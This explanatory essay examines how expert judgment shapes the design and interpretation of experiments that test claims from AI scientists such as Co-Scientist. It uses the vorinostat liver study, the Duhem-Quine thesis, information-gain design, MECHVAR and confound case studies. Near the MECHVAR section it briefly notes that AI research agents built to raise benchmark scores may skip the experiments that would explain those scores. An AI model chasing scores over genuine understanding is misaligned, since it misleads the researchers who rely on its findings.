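# Expert judgment in designing and interpreting the experiments that test AI scientific claims

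## The argument that testing moves expert work instead of ending it

An AI scientist is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, designs or runs experiments and interprets the results with some autonomy. One of the best known is Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, in which a group of language-model agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on interviews with ten of the company's staff, describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem that his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five explanations of how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and the top one matched the team's unpublished answer. Penadés could recognise the answer because his laboratory had already done the work, but most people who receive a hypothesis from an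 AI system have no existing answer to compare it with.

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, and a person who can't tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one will approve both. Many proposed remedies try to make the work easier to judge. A second AI system criticises the first one's output, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, or someone splits the task into pieces small enough for a person to follow. In science these remedies still depend on a competent human reader. Only a few people can judge a claim about, say, gene regulation in scarred livers, and their time is limited. The expert bottleneck is the resulting limit on how many claims can be checked.

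Outcome validation means judging a claim by the results of testing or using it, rather than by an expert's reading of the reasoning behind it. This seems to avoid the need for expert judgment, since a drug can work even if the argument that led to it was odd.

One example is the claim that vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, slows liver scarring by acting on how cells package their DNA. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about how DNA packaging and marking contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist and one of the paper's authors, picked two others from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five in tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked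 the scarring, vorinostat among them, while drugs against Peltz's two did not reduce it. Five targets are far too few to rank the system above the scientist, and many of the authors work for Google's parent company. Still, testing is attractive because the team could compare the targets without settling whose reasoning was better.

### The four premises

The argument that testing only moves the experts' work goes like this:

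1. People can test a claim that no expert can judge directly.
2. A result bears on the claim only through a test design and an interpretation. Test design is the choice of what to intervene on, what to measure, what to compare it with and what result would count against the claim.
3. Neither the design nor the interpretation follows mechanically from the claim or the data.
4. The people who can supply them are largely the same scarce experts.

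So the bottleneck moves, from reading the claim to designing the test and reading its result.

Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument outside science in 1983. She argued that automating a task leaves its human operators to handle the rare, high-stakes failures with less of the skill they need. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies her argument to laboratories.

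The argument concludes that testing moves expert work, but it doesn't establish how much work remains. Testing still saves expert time whenever designing and interpreting the test takes less time than judging the claim by reading would have, and it can save a lot when one test serves many claims. If no expert could have judged the claim by reading, however long they spent, there is no reading time to compare with, and testing is the only way to judge it.

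### What somebody had to decide about vorinostat

The premises about design and interpretation are easiest to assess on a real test. Before the vorinostat result existed, somebody had to decide at least the following:

1. Which hypotheses to pursue. Experts selected the three top-ranked ones, according to Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system's main paper.
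2. Which drug stands in for each target. One target, a protein called BRD4, got three drugs. Each of Peltz's targets got one, so his failures are strictly the failures of two compounds, and a better compound against the same protein might have done better.
3. What to test the drugs in. The liver structures contain several kinds of liver cell and form thick collagen fibres, as scarred livers do. They contain no immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases.
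4. When to give the drug. The team added it together with TGFβ, the signalling protein that sets off the scarring. The test therefore bears on preventing scars. Patients mostly arrive with scars they already have.
5. What to measure. A fluorescent label marked the cells that make collagen, and a count of cell nuclei served to detect poisoning.
6. What to compare with. The team used untreated tissue, tissue with TGFβ alone, and drugs that it already knew to block scarring in this system.

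Nobody could infer these choices from the sentence "vorinostat slows scarring by acting on DNA packaging". Another competent laboratory could have made most of them differently, which would have slightly changed what the result meant.

The data are fairly strong evidence that vorinostat reduced scarring in this tissue, but weaker evidence for the named mechanism. The team followed Co-Scientist's suggestion to map which stretches of DNA were open for use in each cell. TGFβ changed which stretches were open at 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91 percent, which fits the mechanism. But a BRD4 drug reduced them by only 43 percent and also blocked scarring. Drugs against two signalling proteins, p38 and GSK3β, reduced them by 94 and 84 percent, though nobody had listed either protein as a DNA-packaging target.

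One reading is that the packaging changes drive the scarring and vorinostat stops them. Another is that the DNA looks more normal simply because the drug keeps cells from turning into scar-forming cells, as it would with any drug that did this. Guan and colleagues lean toward the first and call the reduction in packaging changes a likely major contributor to the drugs' effect. They may well be right, but the measurements fit both readings. To tell them apart, somebody would have to devise an experiment whose results would be clearly more likely under one reading than the other.

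Even the plainer findings took some judgment. Google DeepMind reports that both successful drug types also promoted regeneration of liver cells. For the BRD4 drugs, the team relied on tissue staining, which showed a clear increase in those cells, although one way of counting them showed no statistically significant increase.

### Whether it has to be the same experts

Mathematics is an exception to the premise that nothing in testing is mechanical. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a computer then checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, which takes some expertise but usually much less than checking the proof. The preprint *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) contrasts this nearly free verification with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only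 partially informative. But many mathematical proofs still exist only in ordinary language, which a computer can't check this way, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them.

The premise most open to attack is that the same scarce experts must do the deciding. To find out whether vorinostat reduces scarring in patients, a team needs people who can run a clinical trial, but those people don't need to understand DNA packaging. They are scarce too, but they are different people from the DNA packaging specialists, and there are more of them. The team needs the specialists to test the second half of the claim, about how the drug works.

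AI systems can also do some of the experimental design. Co-Scientist proposed the DNA-mapping experiment and another that measured gene activity cell by cell, and the team ran both. Scientists may also be able to pass on some of their know-how in writing. Google DeepMind describes "skills", short text files in which scientists explain how to carry out a task so that an AI agent can do it. If these files can capture enough of an expert's judgment, the need for experts will be less of a bottleneck.

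Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), retelling a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Before it started, she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting it. It had mistaken clusters of proteins for the drug when they were the target, and it assumed that the clusters always switch genes on, when some switch them off. It then produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Without the corrections, all 108 would have addressed the wrong question. Making them took little time, but only someone who knew the biology could have done it. In the same account, Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, says AI-written protocols are generally not very good and are closer to recipes.

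Data on chat use weakly support the same argument. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Those follow-ups include simple requests for clarification, and none of these findings concern experiments. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, both intend a scientist to always be in the loop, but that intention doesn't establish that the scientist is indispensable.

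### Throughput and judgment

The four premises concern a judgment bottleneck, the shortage of people who can say which test to run and what its result means. Much of the current discussion of a "validation bottleneck" is instead about throughput. Laboratories can run only so many tests because bench time, money and living cells are limited. A field can have either bottleneck without the other.

Google DeepMind writes mostly about throughput. It argues that AI agents make conjectures abundant, while refutation remains slow because it depends on physical work and institutions. It therefore proposes opening up public research facilities, renting out bench space and building automated laboratories. It acknowledges that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and can't make cells grow faster. In the vorinostat test, for example, the team added the drugs on day 13 of growing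 the tissue and tracked the scarring from day 17 onwards, a schedule that robots would not have shortened.

The best figures on the subject also come from Google, in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study with Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combined 15 million interactions with the Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives more detail on the survey. Of the 637 scientists surveyed, about 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time,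 89 percent spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

These are self-reports from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. The checking burden is also smaller than it first appears, since someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours.

The survey doesn't show how many hours of verification went on deciding what to test or what a result meant. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), which interviews Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leads, explains that what counts as checking depends on the field. A computer scientist reviews code, while a biologist runs an experiment, so part of the biologist's "verifying" time is spent waiting for the laboratory. The published figures don't separate this waiting from the other work. The survey also didn't assess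 the quality of the backlogged hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many deserve a look. He hopes that AI can help to rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody still has to weigh an easy, incremental test against an expensive long shot, and he considers expert judgment core to the scientific method.

More robots would allow more thorough testing. In the vorinostat case, they could try five compounds against each of Peltz's targets instead of one, add the drug a week after the scarring starts, repeat everything in tissue from other donors, and average out random variation. More money would help too. When Pertl reran her MYC request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories are for now limited mostly to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is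 much harder to automate.

But somebody has to think of adding the drug late and see why that matters. Repeating the DNA-mapping experiment a thousand times would measure very precisely how much vorinostat reduces the packaging changes, but it would not show whether those changes cause the scarring or result from it. People who build automated laboratories seem to expect this division of labour. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a planned "lights-out" laboratory at the company Parallel Bio, where robots would pipette and collect data around the clock while biologists concentrate on experimental design.

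The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows what can happen when experiments outpace expert judgment. In 2023 its team announced 41 new inorganic compounds, made in under three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the work and, according to da Silva and colleagues, found that none of the compounds was new and that many of the claims came from errors of analysis. *Nature* later published a correction. The robots worked quickly, but the results were misread, and it took outside specialists to notice.

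da Silva and colleagues add a worry about where such specialists come from. People learn when to distrust a result by running experiments that go wrong, and a young scientist in a fully automated laboratory may run very few. If so, more robots would ease the throughput bottleneck and tighten the other one. Theirs is an opinion piece with no measurements of skill behind it, and self-driving laboratories are too new for anyone to have watched a generation train in them.

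## Choosing a test that can decide between explanations

The vorinostat data fit two explanations. The changes in DNA packaging may drive the scarring, or they may only accompany it. To choose between them, someone has to find a test whose possible results are clearly more likely under one explanation than the other.

Statisticians can calculate how decisive a test is, and a computer can pick the most decisive test from a list. But the calculation needs a list of explanations and a prediction from each one, and much of the expert judgment goes into supplying these.

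### Why logic alone can't settle it

In the nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light consists of particles or waves. Newton's particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had suggested the comparison, thought it would settle the question.

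The French physicist Pierre Duhem disagreed, in early twentieth-century work published in English as *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954). He pointed out that nobody can derive the speed of light in water from the idea that light consists of particles alone. Newton's followers also had to assume something about how water attracts and repels those particles. An auxiliary assumption like this one is separate from the claim being tested but must hold for the result to bear on that claim. More ordinary examples are that the instrument works and that the sample is pure. Foucault's result showed that something in Newton's whole system was wrong, but not which part. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

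Duhem's other objection is that refuting the particle theory of light establishes the wave theory only if light must be one or the other. This objection would hold even if every auxiliary assumption were certain. Proof by contradiction works in mathematics because either a statement or its negation must be true, but a physicist never knows that the list of possible theories is complete. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could be a periodic electrical disturbance, which neither side had considered.

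W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument about auxiliary assumptions from physics to all knowledge. He held that a person's beliefs form a web that is tested against experience as a whole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, can give up that belief, or can decide that they are on the wrong street or hallucinating. Quine concluded that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers often combine Duhem's and Quine's positions as "the Duhem-Quine thesis", a label that Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, calls "something of a misnomer" because the positions differ in important ways.

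Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that people can keep any belief whatever the evidence, not that doing so is always reasonable. Defenders of Quine reply that our standards of reasonableness are also part of the web of belief, so we could revise them. This dispute matters little to someone choosing an experiment, since nobody on the liver team had to consider that they were hallucinating. Duhem's narrower problem did come up, since Peltz's two drugs could have failed because of either the targets or the compounds.

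Duhem answered that scientists use "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the particle theory, dropped it after Foucault's experiment, although he could have kept patching it without contradicting himself. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that scientists can disagree for a long time about which choice is sensible.

Good sense can also mislead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

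Probability shows how good sense can work. Suppose a chemist is 90 percent sure of a claim and, independently, 60 percent sure that a reagent is pure. The test comes out positive if she is right about both and negative otherwise. After a negative result, her confidence in the claim should fall to about 78 percent, and her confidence in the reagent to about 13 percent. Her confidence in the reagent falls further because she trusted it less to begin with. A colleague who was equally sure of the claim but 95 percent sure of the reagent would end up only 31 percent sure of the claim. The two chemists draw different conclusions from the same result because they know different things about reagents.

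### How much a result can tell

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed that test had it been false. She calls this requirement severity. By this standard, the DNA-mapping experiment was a weak test of vorinostat's mechanism because both explanations predicted its result.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the same idea. It is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

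$$\frac{P(E_1\mid y)}{P(E_2\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid E_1)}{P(y\mid E_2)}\times\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two explanations and $y$ is the result.

Suppose an expert thinks vorinostat is equally likely to prevent scarring by changing the packaging ($E_1$) or in some way that doesn't involve the packaging ($E_2$). In test A, the team gives the drug and checks whether the packaging looks more normal. In test B, the team directly alters the packaging at the affected genes, without giving the drug, and checks whether scarring falls. The probabilities in the first two rows of this table are invented for illustration, and the rest are calculated from them.

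| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result under $E_1$ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a positive result under $E_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.125 | 7 |
| Probability of $E_1$ after a positive result | 0.53 | 0.875 |
| Probability of $E_1$ after a negative result | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.014 | 0.296 |

A positive result on test B supports $E_1$ more strongly than a positive result on test A, though someone who wants to confirm $E_1$ might prefer test A because $E_1$ is more likely to pass it. A positive result on test B raises the expert's probability for $E_1$ from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. A positive result on test A raises it only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53, because $E_1$ would probably pass test A even if it were false. The chance that $E_1$ passes test B if it is true is only 0.7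 because the test depends on auxiliary assumptions that could fail. The alteration might not take hold, or it might miss the genes that matter.

Before running a test, nobody knows which result will come, so a planner has to average over the possibilities. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by the information that it can be expected to provide. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain somebody is about which explanation is true:

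$$U(p)=-\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

With two equally likely explanations, the entropy is one bit, and it falls to zero when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment $e$ is the average fall in entropy:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e)=U(p)-\sum_y P(y\mid e)\,U(p_y)$$

In this formula, $p$ stands for the probabilities of the explanations before the experiment and $p_y$ for their probabilities after result $y$. Test B has about twenty times the expected information gain of test A. A negative result on test A would be fairly informative, but the expert should expect one only 15 percent of the time.

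A planner may care about more than information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the more general method of Bayesian experimental design, in which the planner chooses the design with the highest expected utility. Utility can reflect money, time, safety or scarce samples as well as information. If altering the packaging took a year, test A might be a better choice than test B. To compare them, somebody has to decide how many months of work a bit of information is worth.

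### An explanation that nobody listed

These calculations can go badly wrong when a plausible explanation is missing from the list. Suppose the expert has overlooked a third possibility, that vorinostat dampens a signal inside the cell and the packaging merely passes that signal on to the genes that make collagen. Altering the packaging would then reduce scarring too, even though the drug acts on something further upstream. Let the probability of a positive result on test B be 0.7 under this explanation as well, and let the three explanations start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After a positive result, the probability of $E_1$ is

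$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.4\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}=\frac{0.28}{0.46}\approx0.61$$

The expert who left out the third explanation would have put it at 0.875. The result still counts heavily against $E_2$, whose probability falls to about 0.09, but it does not help separate $E_1$ from the third explanation. In Mayo's terms, test B is a severe test against the possibility that packaging plays no part, but not against the possibility that it only passes a signal on.

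Repeating the test makes the mistake worse. After two independent positive results, an expert who considers only two explanations would be 98 percent sure of $E_1$, while one who considers all three would be about 66 percent sure. More positive results could never raise the second figure above two thirds. To learn more, the team would need a different measurement, such as the strength of the upstream signal shortly after the drug is added.

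One remedy is to set aside some probability for "something else". But the expert then also needs the probability of a positive result if something else is true, and nobody can work that out for an unstated explanation. With 0.2 set aside, the probability of $E_1$ after a positive result on test B can be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.875, depending on what the expert guesses for that missing probability.

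Philosophers disagree about how much unlisted explanations should worry us. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence, and that very different theories found later fit it just as well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, for example, also supported the theories that replaced it. Philip Kitcher and others reply that a merely possible rival is no reason to doubt a good theory, and that critics should have to produce an actual rival.

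Kitcher's demand seems fair for a theory that has survived decades of attempts to replace it. It is less reassuring for a claim about a drug mechanism after one round of experiments, since a specialist could probably name several rival explanations in an afternoon, and these may be missing only because nobody asked.

### Where machines choose well

Once somebody has listed the explanations and the available experiments, a machine can choose well among the experiments. An early example is Adam, a robot that King's group built to study what yeast genes do. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

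In 2004 the group published a comparison of its robot with human scientists. According to King, the robot's way of choosing experiments was competitive with that of the humans and substantially more efficient than choosing at random or always taking the cheapest experiment. King is describing his own group's work, but the result is easy to believe, because a computer can keep probabilities for a large number of hypotheses, while people usually consider only a few at a time.

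An ideal planner would also look several experiments ahead. It would consider every possible result of the first experiment, the best second experiment after each result, and so on, then choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. King notes that finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general, so real systems take shortcuts, such as running the experiment with the highest expected information gain at each step.

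The shortcuts can work well in a real laboratory. King cites BATCHIE, a system that designs screens of drug combinations. In a screen of 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after about 4 percent of the possible experiments.

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, measures how much such methods depend on the predictions that they start from. The setting is machine learning, where a change to a system improves its score on a benchmark and several mechanisms could explain why. MECHVAR is a rule for choosing the next experiment. It gives each experiment $e$ the score

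$$V(e)=\sum_h p(h)\,\bigl(m_h(e)-\mu(e)\bigr)^2$$

where $p(h)$ is the current probability of mechanism $h$, $m_h(e)$ is the result that the mechanism predicts, and $\mu(e)$ is the average prediction weighted by those probabilities. The rule picks the experiment with the highest score, which is the one where the predictions of the plausible mechanisms differ most.

The score is a simpler form of a criterion that the statisticians Box and Hill published in 1967. Their criterion compares mechanisms in pairs and measures how far apart their predicted distributions of results are. Guo proves that the score and the criterion always favour the same experiment if the measurement noise is normally distributed and equally large for every mechanism and experiment. When the predictions differ only slightly, the score also ranks experiments in the same order as expected information gain does.

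Guo's main simulation gave each planner five candidate mechanisms, ten possible experiments and a limit of four. Guo made the task harder by often making a wrong mechanism look favourable at the start, then added random errors to the predictions. The typical error was a little over twice the assumed measurement noise in the "moderately wrong" condition and about four and a half times that noise in the "badly wrong" one. The table shows how often each method identified the true mechanism, as a percentage of the 1,250 tasks in each condition. "Test the favourite" means choosing the experiment that best separates the leading mechanism from the average of the others.

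| Predictions | Random choice | Test the favourite | Expected information gain | MECHVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95.9 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderately wrong | 75.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Badly wrong | 50.3 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 65.4 |

In this simulation, the quality of the predictions mattered more than the method of choosing tests. Even random choice found the true mechanism 96 percent of the time when the predictions were right, but no method did better than about 65 percent when they were badly wrong. Being wrong about the amount of noise did much less harm, and MECHVAR still reached 94.7 percent when the true noise was three times the assumed level.

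But four experiments out of ten is a large share, and the choice matters more when the list is longer. With twelve mechanisms, 24 experiments to choose from and moderately wrong predictions, MECHVAR found the true mechanism 93.6 percent of the time after four experiments, compared with 52.3 percent for random choice.

Guo also ran a test on real classifiers that shows what can happen when a system pursues a good score instead of an explanation. The classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits from data in which Guo had planted two shortcuts, clues that a classifier could use without reading the digit. Six hidden set-ups differed in the strength of the digit signal and of each shortcut. The planner had to work out which set-up it faced by removing, flipping or randomising a shortcut, or by scrambling the image, and seeing how accuracy changed.

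One policy always chose the intervention that it expected to leave accuracy highest. It had the same information about the mechanisms as MECHVAR, but after one experiment it identified the right set-up 62 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for MECHVAR and 83 percent for random choice. Averaged over budgets of zero to four experiments, the policy reached 0.78, MECHVAR 0.90 and random choice 0.87. This is a small, artificial example, but many AI research agents are meant to raise a benchmark score, and such an agent may have little reason to run the experiment that would explain the score.

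Guo acknowledges that MECHVAR can't recover when the true mechanism is missing from its list, and that it can't generate new hypotheses or experiments, so it wouldn't help the expert who overlooked the third explanation of vorinostat.

### Inventing a measurement

King distinguishes inventing an experiment from designing or selecting one. Conventional design starts with a known intervention and measurement, and settles matters such as controls and the number of repeats. Selection means choosing from a list of possible experiments or a range of settings.

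Many self-driving laboratories, where software selects experiments and robots run them, work in this second way. They adjust temperatures, concentrations or compositions within limits set by people, often to find the conditions that give the highest yield or the most active catalyst. According to King, an experiment near the predicted optimum may be useful for this purpose and still reveal little about the other possibilities. Adam was looking for explanations, but it too was limited to a fixed set of experiments, on how yeast grows with different nutrients.

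A scientist designing an experiment starts with a hypothesis, background knowledge, and the laboratory's materials and equipment, and has to produce a workable procedure whose possible results would separate the hypothesis from its rivals. In King's breakdown, the scientist first finds something observable that would differ between the explanations, then an intervention and a measurement that would reveal the difference, and finally a sequence of physical actions that doesn't introduce a confound (another factor that could produce the same result).

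The vorinostat team compared drugs. A planner limited to drugs would have had trouble separating the explanations, because a drug can affect a cell in several ways at once. Somebody had to think of test B, which leaves the drug out and alters the packaging directly. Once test B is on the list, a few lines of code can show that it beats test A by a factor of twenty.

AI systems can do some of this inventing. Coscientist, a chemistry agent unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, has planned syntheses, consulted technical documents and written the code to control laboratory robots. King thinks such systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data, and that a truly new experiment may require a new assay or apparatus.

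He is probably right, but human scientists also spend most of their time recombining known procedures. Test B would do the same, since biologists already have tools for altering DNA packaging at chosen genes, and an AI system might well propose it. New instruments, such as the microscope or DNA sequencing, are rarer and seem much harder for current systems to invent.

Language models can also help list rival explanations. They draw on more literature than any person can read, and one might have suggested the third explanation of vorinostat straight away. But King warns that models trained on similar literature may share the same errors. If so, asking five models may be little better than asking one, and all five may miss an explanation that has received little attention in the literature.

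The predictions may be the hardest part to hand over, because a wrong probability looks just like a right one. The strength of test B depends on the 0.1 chance that scarring would fall even if packaging played no part. Suppose the tool that alters the packaging also tends to stress the cells, and stressed cells make less collagen. The right figure might then be 0.5, and a positive result would raise the probability of $E_1$ only to 0.58. Someone who has used the tool on liver cells may already know this, but anyone else would need another experiment to find out.

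## Ruling out confounds

A factor confounds a comparison between two groups if it differs between the groups and affects the outcome by some route other than the one under study. For example, when a tool that alters DNA packaging also stresses the cells, the stress is a confound if it affects the outcome.

Statisticians can split the difference between a treated and an untreated group into two parts. Let $T$ be 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones, let $Y$ be the outcome, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes that a given case would have with and without the treatment. Then

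$$E[Y\mid T{=}1]-E[Y\mid T{=}0]=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid T{=}1]+\bigl(E[Y_0\mid T{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid T{=}0]\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is the average effect of the treatment on the cases that got it. The term in large brackets is the difference the groups would have shown if nobody had received the treatment, and it includes textbook confounds such as sicker patients in one group. The stress on the cells comes with the tool, so it falls in the first term as part of the tool's effect. Separating that stress from the effect of the packaging takes someone who knows what else the tool does.

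Some problems resemble confounds but need different remedies. Random error is the variation from one dish or patient to the next, and its effect shrinks as the team collects more data, whereas a confound's does not. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded value and the true one. If the liver team's microscope had missed a tenth of the cells in every dish, the comparison between drugs would still have been valid. If it had missed them only in the vorinostat dishes, perhaps because the drug dimmed the fluorescent label, the error would have been a confound. A poor proxy is a correctly measured quantity that isn't the one the team cares about. Even a perfect count of collagen-making cells, for example, wouldn't show whether the liver works better.

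### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) reported how often different treatments got rid of kidney stones. The treatments included open surgery and a keyhole operation, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back.

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
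| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery had the higher success rate overall, but open surgery did better for small stones and for large ones. Large stones are harder to remove, and three quarters of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with under a quarter of the keyhole patients. If both groups had had the same mix of stones as all 700 patients combined, and success rates at each size had stayed the same, open surgery would have succeeded 83 percent of the time and keyhole surgery 78 percent, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures.

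The arithmetic is easy once stone size is in the table, but someone had to know that it belonged there, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. Suppose the rows had instead divided patients by something the operation changes, such as the amount of bleeding. Even with the same numbers, the bottom row might then have been the better guide, because bleeding would be part of how the operation helps or harms patients.

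Stone size may not have been the only confound. The open operations dated from 1972 to 1980 and the keyhole ones from 1980 to 1985, so the keyhole patients may also have had better scans and aftercare. The differences between the treatments within each size group are also small enough that chance could explain them. The data clearly show that the raw comparison was misleading, but they are much weaker evidence that open surgery was better.

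### Controls, blinding and randomization

A control is a comparison case that should match the treated case in everything except the factor under study, but in practice it matches only in the factors the experimenter thought of. If a drug is dissolved in alcohol, for example, the experimenter has to remember to add the same amount of alcohol to the control dishes. The liver team also used a positive control, drugs already known to block scarring, which showed that the tissue could respond to a working drug.

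Blinding hides which cases got the treatment, so people's expectations can't create a difference. Patients who know they got the new drug may report feeling better, and a doctor who knows may interpret a borderline scan more favorably. A surgeon removing stones can't be blinded to the operation, but the person who checks the scan for remaining stones can be.

Randomization assigns treatment by chance. It would have spread the large stones and the 1970s patients across both operations, even if nobody knew that size or date mattered. In the equation above, it makes the term in large brackets zero on average, even for causes nobody has thought of.

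Random assignment removes part of the expert's work, which is a good objection to the claim that testing always needs experts. Someone with no knowledge of kidneys could have tossed a coin for each patient and got a fairer comparison than a specialist studying old hospital records.

Random assignment balances the groups only on average, but this is a minor problem. With 20 patients, ten of them severely ill, a random split into equal groups puts seven or more of the severe cases on one side about 18 percent of the time. With 200 patients, half of them severely ill, the chance that 70 or more of the severe cases land on one side is below one in a million. Ordinary statistical tests account for these chance imbalances.

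A larger limitation is that randomization doesn't change the first term of the equation. It makes the groups alike before the treatment but doesn't remove anything that comes with the treatment. If the bottle of drug contains something else, every treated dish gets that too. Randomization also can't separate the effects of a treatment that changes two things at once, as the packaging tool does, or correct a faulty instrument or a measure that doesn't capture what it is supposed to. All of these problems can remain in a perfectly randomized, blinded experiment with thousands of cases.

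### The arsenic bacterium

All known life needs phosphorus, but in December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium could use arsenic instead, even in its DNA. The bacterium, GFAJ-1, came from the arsenic-rich sediment of Mono Lake in California. In a medium with no added phosphate, the cells grew only if the team supplied arsenate, the arsenic counterpart of phosphate. The DNA also seemed to contain arsenic in place of about 4 percent of its phosphorus.

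The growth experiment had a sensible control, the same medium without arsenate, in which the cells failed to grow. Critics responded with two different claims that the materials were contaminated.

The growth medium "without phosphate" still held traces of it, and according to Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, earlier studies suggest that such traces can support moderate growth. These traces wouldn't explain why nothing grew in the control flasks without arsenate. But David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, holds that the arsenate itself contained phosphate, as Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports. If he is right, every flask that got arsenate also got extra phosphate, and assigning the flasks at random would not have removed this confound.

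The other allegation concerns arsenic in the DNA samples. The cells had grown in a liquid full of arsenate, and some of the arsenate could have clung to the DNA without being part of it. One of the eight technical comments that *Science* published in 2011 argued that the team hadn't purified its samples enough.

Reaves and colleagues, including the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, tested whether the arsenic was part of the DNA, using cells from the original team. Their first DNA samples contained loose arsenate at levels similar to those in the 2010 paper. Three washes with distilled water removed most of it. After further purification, the instrument detected none, so arsenic was less than 0.1 percent of the phosphorus. The DNA also did not fall to pieces during two months in a fridge. Chemists expect bonds between arsenate and DNA to break quickly in water, so DNA with 4 percent arsenic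 should have fallen apart in that time.

Their growth results are harder to interpret. GFAJ-1 wouldn't grow in the published medium, even with plenty of phosphate, until they added a nutrient such as the amino acid glutamate. It then grew equally well with and without arsenate. They call the cause of the discrepancy unclear, but suggest that the original arsenate, whose supplier and purity they didn't know, may have contained something that served the same purpose as glutamate. That wouldn't easily explain why the cells in the 2010 paper also grew well on phosphate without arsenate. Sanders's explanation fits that pattern better. A second team, at ETH Zurich, also concluded that the microbe tolerates arsenic and scavenges phosphorus very well, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*.

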